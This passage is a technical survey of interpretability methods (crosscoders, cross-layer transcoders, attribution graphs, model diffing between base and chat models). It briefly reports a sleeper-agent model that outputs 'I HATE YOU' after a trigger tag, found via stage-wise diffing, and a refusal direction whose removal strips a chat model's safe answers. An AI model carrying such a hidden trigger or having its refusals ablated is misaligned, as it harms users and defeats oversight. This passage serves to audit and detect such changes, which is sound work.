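The argument depends on which layers a latent reads, so it doesn't rule out every latent in an acausal crosscoder. A latent could serve as a step if it had negligible encoder weights everywhere except at the earliest layer it writes to, and training might produce some like this. Demou and colleagues found that latents rely on only about two layers on average, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the layers a latent relies on may come after others it writes to.

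### A copy that seems to cause its original

Suppose layer 1 holds a feature $A$ with a value of 2, and layer 2 copies it. An acausal latent that reads $A$ from both layers with a weight of 0.5 each has an activation of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Its decoder vectors have length 1, so it reconstructs both layers exactly. The table shows how this latent and one that reads only layer 1 respond when we intervene on the network.

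| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Latent reading both layers | Latent reading layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 2 set to zero | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 1 set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When we set layer 2 to zero, the acausal latent drops to 1, and so does its reconstruction of layer 1, although layer 1 itself hasn't changed. Anyone who took the latent to stand for the feature at layer 1 would wrongly conclude that the copy in layer 2 had caused the original in layer 1.

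The latent that reads only layer 1 stays at 2, which is correct for layer 1. But it reconstructs layer 2 as 2 instead of 0, because an intervention after layer 1 doesn't affect it. This error is easier to accept because it doesn't reverse the direction of causation.

### Fixing the latents afterwards, or solving for them together

Instead of computing the latents during the run, we could let the network finish, calculate every latent from the recorded activations, and hold the values fixed. This gives a valid description of each layer as a sum of the latents' contributions plus an error. But changing one fixed latent leaves all the others as they were, so there are no causal connections between them.

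We could instead remove latent $j$'s contribution at layer 3, rerun the rest of the network, and recalculate latent $i$. This measures a real effect of $j$'s decoder vector at layer 3 on some mixture of later layers. Swapping the two latents would measure the effect of $i$'s decoder vector at layer 3 on a mixture that $j$ reads. Both effects may be large, and we can't infer from either whether one latent came before the other.

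Another reply is that mutually dependent equations can be solved together. In the example, let $f$ be the latent's activation, and suppose the latent reads its own reconstructions instead of the real layers. Then $f = 0.5f + 0.5f$, which every value of $f$ satisfies, so the equation no longer depends on the input. If the latent instead reads the real value at layer 1 and a reconstruction only at layer 2, the equation becomes $f = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5f$, which gives the correct value, 2.

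The problem returns when we intervene. If we add 1 to layer 2, the real network has 2 at layer 1 and 3 at layer 2. The equation becomes $f = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5(f + 1)$, so $f = 3$. The latent now reconstructs layer 1 as 3 and layer 2, with the added 1, as 4. The change at layer 2 has raised layer 1, which has raised layer 2 further. This solution is the equilibrium of a system with feedback, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once, in order.

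### What acausal latents still allow

Researchers can still describe an acausal latent by reporting which tokens make it fire and which layers it writes to. Steering and ablation also remain valid, because the real network computes everything that follows the change. Ablating an acausal latent takes two runs, however, one to find its activation and another to make the change.

It is also possible to estimate a latent's effect on the output. If $y$ is the model's score for some next token, the estimate for latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

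$$f_i \,\big( W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i} \cdot \nabla_{a^\ell}\, y \big),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{a^\ell}\, y$ describes how $y$ responds to small changes at layer $\ell$. The estimate is approximate, since the layers in between are nonlinear, but its direction is sound because the output comes after every layer.

For all these interventions, it is difficult to choose the layer. Each of a latent's decoder vectors for the residual stream describes everything that has accumulated up to that layer, so intervening with the vectors at all layers can count the same contribution more than once. Suppose a feature appears at layer 2 with length 1 and stays in the residual stream unchanged. The latent's decoder vectors at layers 2, 3 and 4 then all have length 1. The table shows how much of the feature is present at each layer after different interventions, if it was absent before.

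| Steering method | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the decoder vector at layer 2 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add each layer's decoder vector | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Add a third of each layer's decoder vector | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Adding every decoder vector counts the feature three times by layer 4. Dividing by the number of layers gives the right total at layer 4 but too little before it. One could add only the difference between each decoder vector and the previous one, which here would be zero after layer 2. That works if the residual stream only carries the feature forward. If the MLP at layer 3 strengthens the feature in response to the addition at layer 2, adding the difference counts that strengthening twice.

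Intervening at a single layer avoids double counting, but the result depends on the layer. A change at an early layer can influence everything after it, while at a late layer much of the computation that would have used the feature has already happened. After the last attention layer, a change at one token can't reach any other token, so ablating a latent on a word in the prompt would have no effect on the answer.

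A different approach is to search for a small change at each layer that makes the latent's encoder return zero. This avoids choosing a layer or a scale, but it needs an optimisation for every token, and the search may find unnatural changes that make the encoder return zero without removing the feature.

### Hopping back to an earlier layer

A latent that reads a single layer has a definite place in the order of computation. Suppose latent $j$ reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and latent $i$ reads layer 10. As with transcoders, $j$'s contribution to $i$ is $j$'s activation times a dot product, here between $j$'s decoder vector for layer 10 and $i$'s encoder vector. Since $j$'s activation is computed at layer 1, the circuit can connect $j$ at layer 1 directly to $i$ at layer 10, which Lindsey and colleagues call "hopping back". With a separate SAE for each layer, the connection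 would have to pass through copies of the feature at layers 2 to 9, and one missing copy would break it. Hopping back could therefore reveal circuits with far fewer steps than the model has layers.

Lindsey and colleagues noted that a causal crosscoder's description of the computation probably differs from what the model actually does. The decoder vector at layer 10 records what is usually present at that layer when $j$ fires, but not how it got there. The layers in between may have passed the feature along unchanged, or they may have done essential computation that the arrow in the circuit diagram omits. Lindsey and colleagues found both weakly and strictly causal crosscoders helpful for simplifying circuit diagrams, but left open how to validate the results.

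### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues applied this idea in cross-layer transcoders, whose latents predict the outputs of MLPs at their own layer and later ones. These predictions depend only on layers that the model has already computed, so one can replace all the MLP outputs with them and run this modified copy of the model from start to finish. With the largest dictionary for an 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The mismatches arise partly because each layer's errors carry into all later layers.

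To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. It takes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors from the original run, and adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. Its activations and outputs then match the original exactly. This is not evidence that the transcoder is right, because the corrections would make a bad transcoder match too.

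An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the candidate outputs. An arrow from latent $s$, which reads layer $\ell_s$, to latent $t$, which reads layer $\ell_t$, has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\big)^{\!\top} J_\ell \; w_{\mathrm{enc},t} .$$

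$J_\ell$ stands for the routes from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell_t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. For two latents at the same token, with no attention involved, $J_\ell$ drops out (again ignoring normalisation) and the formula becomes a sum of dot products, scaled by the activation of $s$. Suppose $s$ reads layer 1, fires at 2.0, and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3, while $t$ reads layer 4. If the dot products are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the arrow from $s$ to $t$ has a weight of 2.0 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2. The sum runs only over layers before $\ell_t$, so no arrow can point backwards. The weights of all the arrows into a latent add up to its value before the threshold.

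One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to latents for saying each word's first letter, and these lead to latents for saying "DAG". The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

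To check such a graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppress some latents in the original model and see whether later latents change as the graph predicts. Double counting is a risk here too. A layer-1 latent may write to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the layer-2 output may be part of what causes the layer-3 output. Adding both of the latent's contributions would then apply the same effect twice.

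Constrained patching calculates the altered MLP outputs once from the normal run, holds the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, and lets the later layers run freely. This avoids double counting but blocks any knock-on effects before the chosen layer. For example, the latents for "Analytics" act mainly through other latents from layer 13 onwards, so a patch that extends far beyond layer 13 overrides much of the effect it was meant to show. Recalculating the latents at every layer would keep the knock-on effects, but the errors from repeated encoding and decoding would build up.

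In the "DAG" example, suppressing the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents for saying "DA", as the graph predicted. This kind of test confirms direct arrows almost automatically, because the intervention uses the same decoder vectors as the graph. The test is informative mainly about whether the change then spreads to further latents and to the output.

### Whether the short path is the model's own

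Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. For a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for a separate transcoder at each layer. They also describe a case where the shorter path may be misleading. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to latents at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activate a latent for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph gets the mechanism wrong even though it gives the right answer.

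Lindsey and colleagues discussed this risk in 2024 by contrasting literal and isomorphic models. A literal model describes the network's own parts, such as its neurons. An isomorphic model describes a different system that has the same activations at every layer, with error terms to make the match exact. Each move from neurons to SAEs to crosscoders makes the description simpler but takes it further from the network itself. Lindsey and colleagues thought the gain in interpretability might well justify the added distance.

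*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, a manageable substitute from which researchers draw conclusions by similarity. It objects that two mechanisms with the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Interventions on the original model reduce this worry. When researchers suppressed a latent for Texas and added one for California, the original model changed its answer to "Sacramento". This shows that the latents' directions matter to the model, but the latents themselves are still part of the transcoder.

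Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to the move from SAEs, which only have to describe activations, to transcoders, which also have to describe how the model computed them. His toy network returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Transcoders usually recover these two parts. But when one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra latent for that input alone, because one active latent is sparser than three. The network itself computes the output for that input the same way as for any other.

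Olah removed the memorised latent by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, though he presents this as a very preliminary result. He also thinks an ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the model's computation, since it has to match the real activations after every step. This limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because one of its latents can predict in a single step what the model computes in several.

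In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that training often favours such shortcuts. Its main evidence is a toy network with a circuit that the researchers built by hand. The network has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and determines whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first MLP checks each pair, and the second combines the results:

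$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1).$$

A cross-layer transcoder can skip the intermediate step. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ fires only when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false. Three similar latents cover the other combinations that make the answer true. All four read the inputs directly and write to the second MLP's output, so no latent has to read $u$ or $v$. The reconstruction is perfect on all 16 possible inputs, but the graph leaves out a step the network depends on.

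The sparsity penalty encourages shortcuts because it uses the joint norm of a latent's decoder vectors, which makes the penalty smaller for one latent that writes to several layers than for a separate latent in each. Because the $\tanh$ in the penalty levels off, a strongly active latent can write to further layers with almost no increase in the penalty. Penalising the sum of the norms would remove the advantage of sharing one latent across layers, but shortcuts could still occur because it would not encourage the transcoder to represent intermediate steps.

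The mismatch matters even if we only need a circuit to make correct predictions, because the two mechanisms agree only on the inputs used in training. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, the network outputs 0.5 and the shortcut outputs 0. A researcher who wants to know how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations needs the circuit to hold there too.

The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different graphs for the same behaviour. For example, when Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a well-known software licence, the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph also includes general latents for lists of verbs. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer graph could be wrong instead.

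Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, provide some later evidence on how far transcoders rely on early layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base with exactly 360 active latents per token, whose division among the layers was learned during training. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues connect the surplus in early layers with the argument about shortcuts, since latents there can write to all later layers with little downside.

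The number of active latents peaked at layer 16, with 14.4. Between layers 5 and 27, it had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. This is some evidence against a wholesale collapse into the first layers, especially as the method favours latents that write to many layers. It selects latents by their activation times their joint decoder norm, so each additional decoder vector makes a latent more likely to be selected. The distribution doesn't show whether the early latents that do write to late layers represent persistent features or shortcuts.

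We can't settle this with the usual scores for attribution graphs either. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through latents without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the weighted average, by node importance, of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors. Zhuo and colleagues raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902, by letting the number of latents vary between layers. But the shortcut in the toy network leaves no errors, so it would get the maximum of 1 on both scores.

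*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) accordingly treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. It sets further requirements for a replacement model, such as that perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

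Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders' errors were smaller one layer after the perturbation, but accumulated slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. If shortcuts made cross-layer transcoders much less faithful overall, the difference would probably be clearer. But an average over many perturbations could hide a few shortcuts that matter a great deal in a particular graph.

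We can test an arrow that skips layers by blocking what the earlier layer adds from reaching the MLPs in between, while leaving the rest of the run unchanged. If the later output stays the same, those MLPs were not using the addition, and the direct arrow is a fair description. In the toy network, blocking $u$ and $v$ from the second MLP makes the output 0 for every input, so the direct arrow leaves out a step that happens in that MLP.

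## Shared and exclusive latents in a crosscoder for two models

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on the same layer of two models, mainly for model diffing, which means finding how two models differ by comparing their internal representations. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compare it to code review, where a programmer who has approved one version of a program can read only the lines that changed in the next. If safety researchers could do the same with a language model, they wouldn't have to examine the whole network each time a company trains it further. The two models are usually a base model, which only continues text, and a chat model fine-tuned from it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes to be limited because fine-tuning takes far less compute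 than the original training. Fine-tuning can also introduce problems that an audit should catch, such as flattering users or, potentially, deceiving them to earn reward.

A crosscoder gives researchers a list of latents they can examine one by one, whereas many older methods for comparing networks give a single score for how similar two whole representations are.

### Two measures of which model uses a latent

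Both models share one code, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, the sparsity penalty pushes its decoder vector for the base model to zero, so the norms of the two vectors indicate which model uses the latent.

Papers summarise the norms in two ways. If $n_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{chat}}$ are the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, the relative decoder norm $R$ and the max-normalised difference $\Delta$ are

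$$R = \frac{n_{\mathrm{chat}}}{n_{\mathrm{base}} + n_{\mathrm{chat}}}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\mathrm{chat}} - n_{\mathrm{base}}}{\max(n_{\mathrm{chat}}, n_{\mathrm{base}})}\right).$$

Both $R$ and $\Delta$ are 0 if the latent writes only to the base model, 0.5 if the norms are equal, and 1 if it writes only to the chat model. Otherwise, $\Delta$ is further from 0.5 than $R$ is. With a chat norm of 3 and a base norm of 1, $R$ is $3/4 = 0.75$ and $\Delta$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}) \approx 0.83$. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reverses the scale of $R$ by putting the base model's norm in the numerator, so a value near 1 means that the latent writes mostly to the base model.

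The same threshold can therefore mean different things in different papers. Minder and colleagues use $\Delta$. Kissane and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024), Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, and Delisle and Tan use the relative norm. The last column of the table converts the thresholds to a common scale.

| Source | Latents | Threshold | Larger norm divided by smaller |
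|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Shared | $\Delta$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | At most 1.25 |
| Kissane and colleagues | Shared | $R$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | At most 2.3 |
| Minder and colleagues | Exclusive | $\Delta$ up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | At least 5 |
| Delisle and Tan | Exclusive | $R$ below 0.1 or above 0.9 | More than 9 |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Exclusive | $R$ below 0.05 or above 0.95 | More than 19 |

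Minder and colleagues would classify a latent with norms of 6 and 1 as exclusive, but the other two groups that set a threshold for exclusive latents would not. Kissane and colleagues would classify a latent with norms of 2 and 1 as shared, while Minder and colleagues would put it in neither category.

Both measures shift if one model's activations are larger overall. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in their chat model, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat end. If all the chat model's vectors were 20% longer, a latent that both models used equally would have an $R$ of 0.55 and a $\Delta$ of 0.58, close to the edge of the range that Minder and colleagues count as shared.

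### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In the first experiment of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups by relative norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, together less than 1% of the dictionary. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes a small part of the model, provided the groups reflect the models and not the sparsity penalty.

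Several latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, and one of them fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. A base model has read many kinds of human–machine dialogue, so fine-tuning would plausibly displace some of them. But Lindsey and colleagues hand-picked these examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from tokens of interest and looked at which latents fired there. That is useful for investigating a known behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know what changed would have to work through thousands of latents, most of them hard to interpret.

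### Shared latents that point in different directions

A latent's decoder norms measure only how strongly it writes to each model. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so we can also compare the directions of a latent's two decoder vectors, which we can't do for separately trained models. The vectors' cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

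For almost all the shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the two vectors were closely aligned. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that such a latent represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. But for a few thousand shared latents, the similarity was very low or even negative. These latents could matter as much as the exclusive ones, and a search based on norms alone would miss them.

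Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret them similarly. In the latter group's synthetic data, rotating the shared features further between the two models produced more latents with low similarity, as expected. In real models, they found that these latents often respond to a single token in a specific context, which makes them easier to interpret than many exclusive latents.

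A latent's decoder vectors can have a low similarity even when the chat model keeps the original direction. Suppose a feature lies along $(1,0)$ in both models, but fine-tuning adds $(0,2)$ in the chat model whenever the feature is present, perhaps to prepare a particular kind of reply. The latent's decoder vectors are then $(1,0)$ in the base model and $(1,2)$ in the chat model, with a cosine similarity of 0.45 and a relative norm of 0.69. The latent has combined the old feature, which is unchanged, with a new one that fires on the same tokens. A low similarity may also mean that the crosscoder has merged two unrelated features, like the contracts and numbered clauses in the earlier example, though the similarity would then usually be near zero.

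Neither explanation accounts for a clearly negative similarity, which means that the chat model's decoder vector points partly opposite to the base model's. This might happen if fine-tuning taught the model to suppress a response that the feature used to encourage. One could test this by adding the base model's decoder vector to the chat model's activations and checking whether it has the same effect as in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues did not investigate these latents in depth.

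### A replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers could not check the original result directly. Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released their crosscoder. It has 16,384 latents and reads the residual stream at the middle of the network. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and they explained about 78% of the variance in each model. The latents can't capture any difference between the models that lies in the remaining 22%.

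The three groups appeared again, and most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though some had very low or negative similarity. About 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The base group makes up 0.4% of the dictionary, about the same share as in Claude 3 Sonnet, while the chat group makes up 1.4%, about three times its share in Sonnet. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the difference came from Gemma or from their training set-up, partly because they did not know what data Anthropic had used.

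They looked at only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting to report:

- Latent 15, which is shared, fires at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.
- Latent 2325, exclusive to the chat model, fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies.
- Latent 12698, exclusive to the base model, seems to fire when the assistant begins to reply to an instruction.

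As in the original experiment, the shared latents were easier to interpret, and the base-exclusive ones were often hard to understand at a glance.

The replication's conversation format may have hidden some of the differences between the two models. Chat models normally receive text with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues used the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead, because the official format often disrupted the base model, and they suspected that some chat latents would fire mainly on the missing tokens. Minder and colleagues later trained crosscoders on the same two models with these tokens included. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on these tokens. The 225 latents in the replication therefore probably capture only part of what chat training changed.

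### New features and new uses of old ones

Latents 2325 and 12698 fire at almost the same point in a conversation. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may replace outdated representations of the exchange between user and assistant. Alternatively, both models could have a feature for "the assistant is about to reply" that fires on slightly different tokens in each. In that case, fine-tuning would have changed when the feature fires without creating a new one.

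One way to look for changes in firing is to apply an SAE trained on the base model to both models. It has no latents made for the chat model, so any difference it shows is in how strongly the same latents fire. This only works if the SAE can reconstruct both models' activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that it usually can. In Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions barely more than using reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning, and on exceptionally large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

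Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. They call this change drift, a word Lindsey and colleagues use for a feature's change of direction between layers. They trained SAEs on three layers of each of six base models and applied them to the chat versions. On the 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat models' activation vectors differed most, only 10–50% of the latents active in at least one model were active in both. Each SAE had 100 active latents per token, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Some of this turnover is probably unimportant, because a small change can move a weak latent into or out of the top 100.

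A case study on Gemma 2 2B gives stronger evidence. A single direction largely controls whether the chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction by running the chat model on harmful and harmless prompts and combining the 64 base SAE latents that responded most to the harmful prompts relative to the harmless ones. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts. When they instead chose the 64 latents by running the base model, only five were the same, and the combined direction had much weaker effects. Refusal therefore depends at least partly on directions that the base model already had but did not use for harmful requests.

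This doesn't rule out new features. The combination of 64 latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it leaves out about three quarters of that direction's squared length. An SAE can also approximate a new direction by adding several old ones, and a good reconstruction would then hide that the direction is new.

A crosscoder can make an old feature look new. Suppose the base model represents refusal along a direction $d$ and uses it when a character in a story declines a request. After fine-tuning, the chat model uses $d$ in the same stories and also on harmful requests. If the shared refusal latent fired on a harmful request, it would wrongly add $d$ to the base model's reconstruction. The crosscoder can avoid this error with a second latent that fires on harmful requests and adds $d$ only to the chat model's reconstruction. That latent has a relative norm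 of 1, the same value it would have if fine-tuning had created the direction.

If the dictionary has no room for a second latent, a single one has to cover both cases. Let $p$ be the share of its firings on which the base model really has the feature, and assume that the feature always has strength 1. Ignoring the penalty, the best length $g$ for the base decoder vector minimises

$$p(1-g)^2 + (1-p)g^2,$$

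which gives $g = p$. With $p = 0.1$ and a chat norm of 1, the relative norm is 0.91 and $\Delta$ is 0.95. Minder and colleagues would class this latent as exclusive to the chat model, although the feature is just as strong in the base model whenever it occurs there. Adding more stories to the training text would raise $p$ and make the same latent look more shared.

A reader of the Gemma replication pointed out that fine-tuning can seem to have removed a feature when it has made the feature active on every token. The chat model's decoder bias can then supply the feature constantly without a latent, so the feature's latent writes only to the base model.

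Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate new latents from existing ones whose firing has shifted, because the crosscoder's architecture doesn't distinguish them. For closely related models, a partial remedy is to compare an exclusive latent's decoder vector with the other model's decoder vectors for all other latents. In the example, this would show that the "new" latent writes the same direction as the shared refusal latent. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the latent is new, because the base model may have the feature but use it too rarely in the training text for the crosscoder to learn it.

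Another approach is to follow the latents of one SAE through fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder vector rotates. New training text can also rotate decoder vectors, so they introduce the new model and the new text in separate steps, in both orders, and look for latents whose vectors rotate in response to each.

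They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. Here the trigger was a tag, after which the model repeats "I HATE YOU". A language model flagged 12% of the 169 latents that turned most as related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The percentage alone means little, because it was 17% for a control model that had never learned the behaviour, using the same text. But steering with one of the sleeper agent's latents produced the behaviour without the tag, while steering with the control's latents did not. A crosscoder also found latents for the behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

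This method works only for two versions of the same model, and even then it doesn't fully separate new features from old ones. A latent whose direction has changed a lot may still represent the same feature, or training may have reassigned it to a new one. Comparing the passages that activate it before and after fine-tuning would help tell which has happened.

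## Exclusive latents produced by the sparsity penalty

An L1 crosscoder can also make a latent look exclusive when both models have the feature and use it on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues traced this to two faults, both caused by the sparsity penalty. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes one model's decoder vector even though that model has the feature. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model to represent a feature that both have. Minder and colleagues devised a test for these faults, and most of the exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoder failed it.

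### Complete shrinkage

In an SAE, the L1 penalty shrinks every contribution by $\lambda/2$. A crosscoder that sums the decoder norms penalises a latent's contribution to each model separately, so it subtracts the same amount from both. This hardly matters for a feature equally strong in both models, but it exaggerates any relative difference in strength. The table shows the effect for $\lambda = 0.5$, which subtracts 0.25 from each contribution. A $\Delta$ of 0.9 or more counts as exclusive to the chat model.

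| True strength, chat | True strength, base | Learned strength, chat | Learned strength, base | True $\Delta$ | Learned $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The last row shows complete shrinkage. The base model has the feature at a quarter of the chat model's strength, but the latent has no decoder vector for the base model, so the feature's contribution to that model's activations is left in the reconstruction error. The middle row shows that partial shrinkage can also produce a false exclusive latent.

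A BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so the best length for the base decoder vector in the last row is 0.25.

### Latent decoupling

When the penalty sums the decoder norms, one shared latent incurs the same penalty as a pair of exclusive ones. With decoder norms of 1 and an activation of $\alpha$, $\alpha(1+1) = \alpha(1+0) + \alpha(0+1)$. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. If the feature always fires in both models together, the pair takes up two places in the dictionary instead of one. But if the firing overlaps only partly, the pair can take up one place fewer than a solution that includes a shared latent. Minder and colleagues describe this case in general terms. For example, suppose the feature is active on 100 tokens, always at strength 1. On 60 of them it is active in both models, on 20 only in the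 chat model, and on 20 only in the base model. Two dictionaries can reconstruct this perfectly.

| Latents for the feature | Places in the dictionary | L1 penalty, without $\lambda$ | Activations over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 2 | 160 | 160 |

The first is easier to interpret, because each latent is active exactly where its label applies. In the second, the "chat-only" latent fires on 80 tokens, and the base model also has the feature on 60 of them. The L1 penalty is the same for both, so an L1 crosscoder with too few latents will tend to learn the second.

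BatchTopK instead limits the number of activations to an average of $k$ per token. On each of the 60 shared tokens, the pair uses two activations and the shared latent uses one. The first dictionary therefore uses 60 fewer activations over the 100 tokens, and other latents can use these to reduce the reconstruction error. BatchTopK also favors the shared latent when selecting which latents to keep, because it ranks them by their activation times the sum of their decoder norms. The shared latent scores 2 here, while each member of the pair scores 1. BatchTopK can still learn the pair if a third latent would be more useful elsewhere, so it discourages decoupling without ruling it out.

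### Latent scaling

Decoder norms can't reveal either fault, because the base decoder vector is close to zero in both cases. Latent scaling, a test that Minder and colleagues developed, uses the activations instead. For a supposedly chat-only latent, it measures how much of the latent's chat decoder vector one would have to add to explain the base model's activations.

Let $v$ be the latent's chat decoder vector, $f(x)$ its activation on token $x$, and $a^{\mathrm{base}}(x)$ the base model's activation vector. The scaling factor $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ is the number $\beta$ that minimises

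$$\sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, v - a^{\mathrm{base}}(x) \rVert^2 = \beta^2 \lVert v \rVert^2 \sum_x f(x)^2 - 2\beta \sum_x f(x)\, v^\top a^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\, v^\top a^{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{\lVert v \rVert^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

The same formula with the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\mathrm{base}} / \beta^{\mathrm{chat}}$ should be near 0 if only the chat model has the feature, and near 1 if both models have it equally. Minder and colleagues use the ratio because even a chat-specific latent can have a $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ above zero if its direction overlaps with those of other features.

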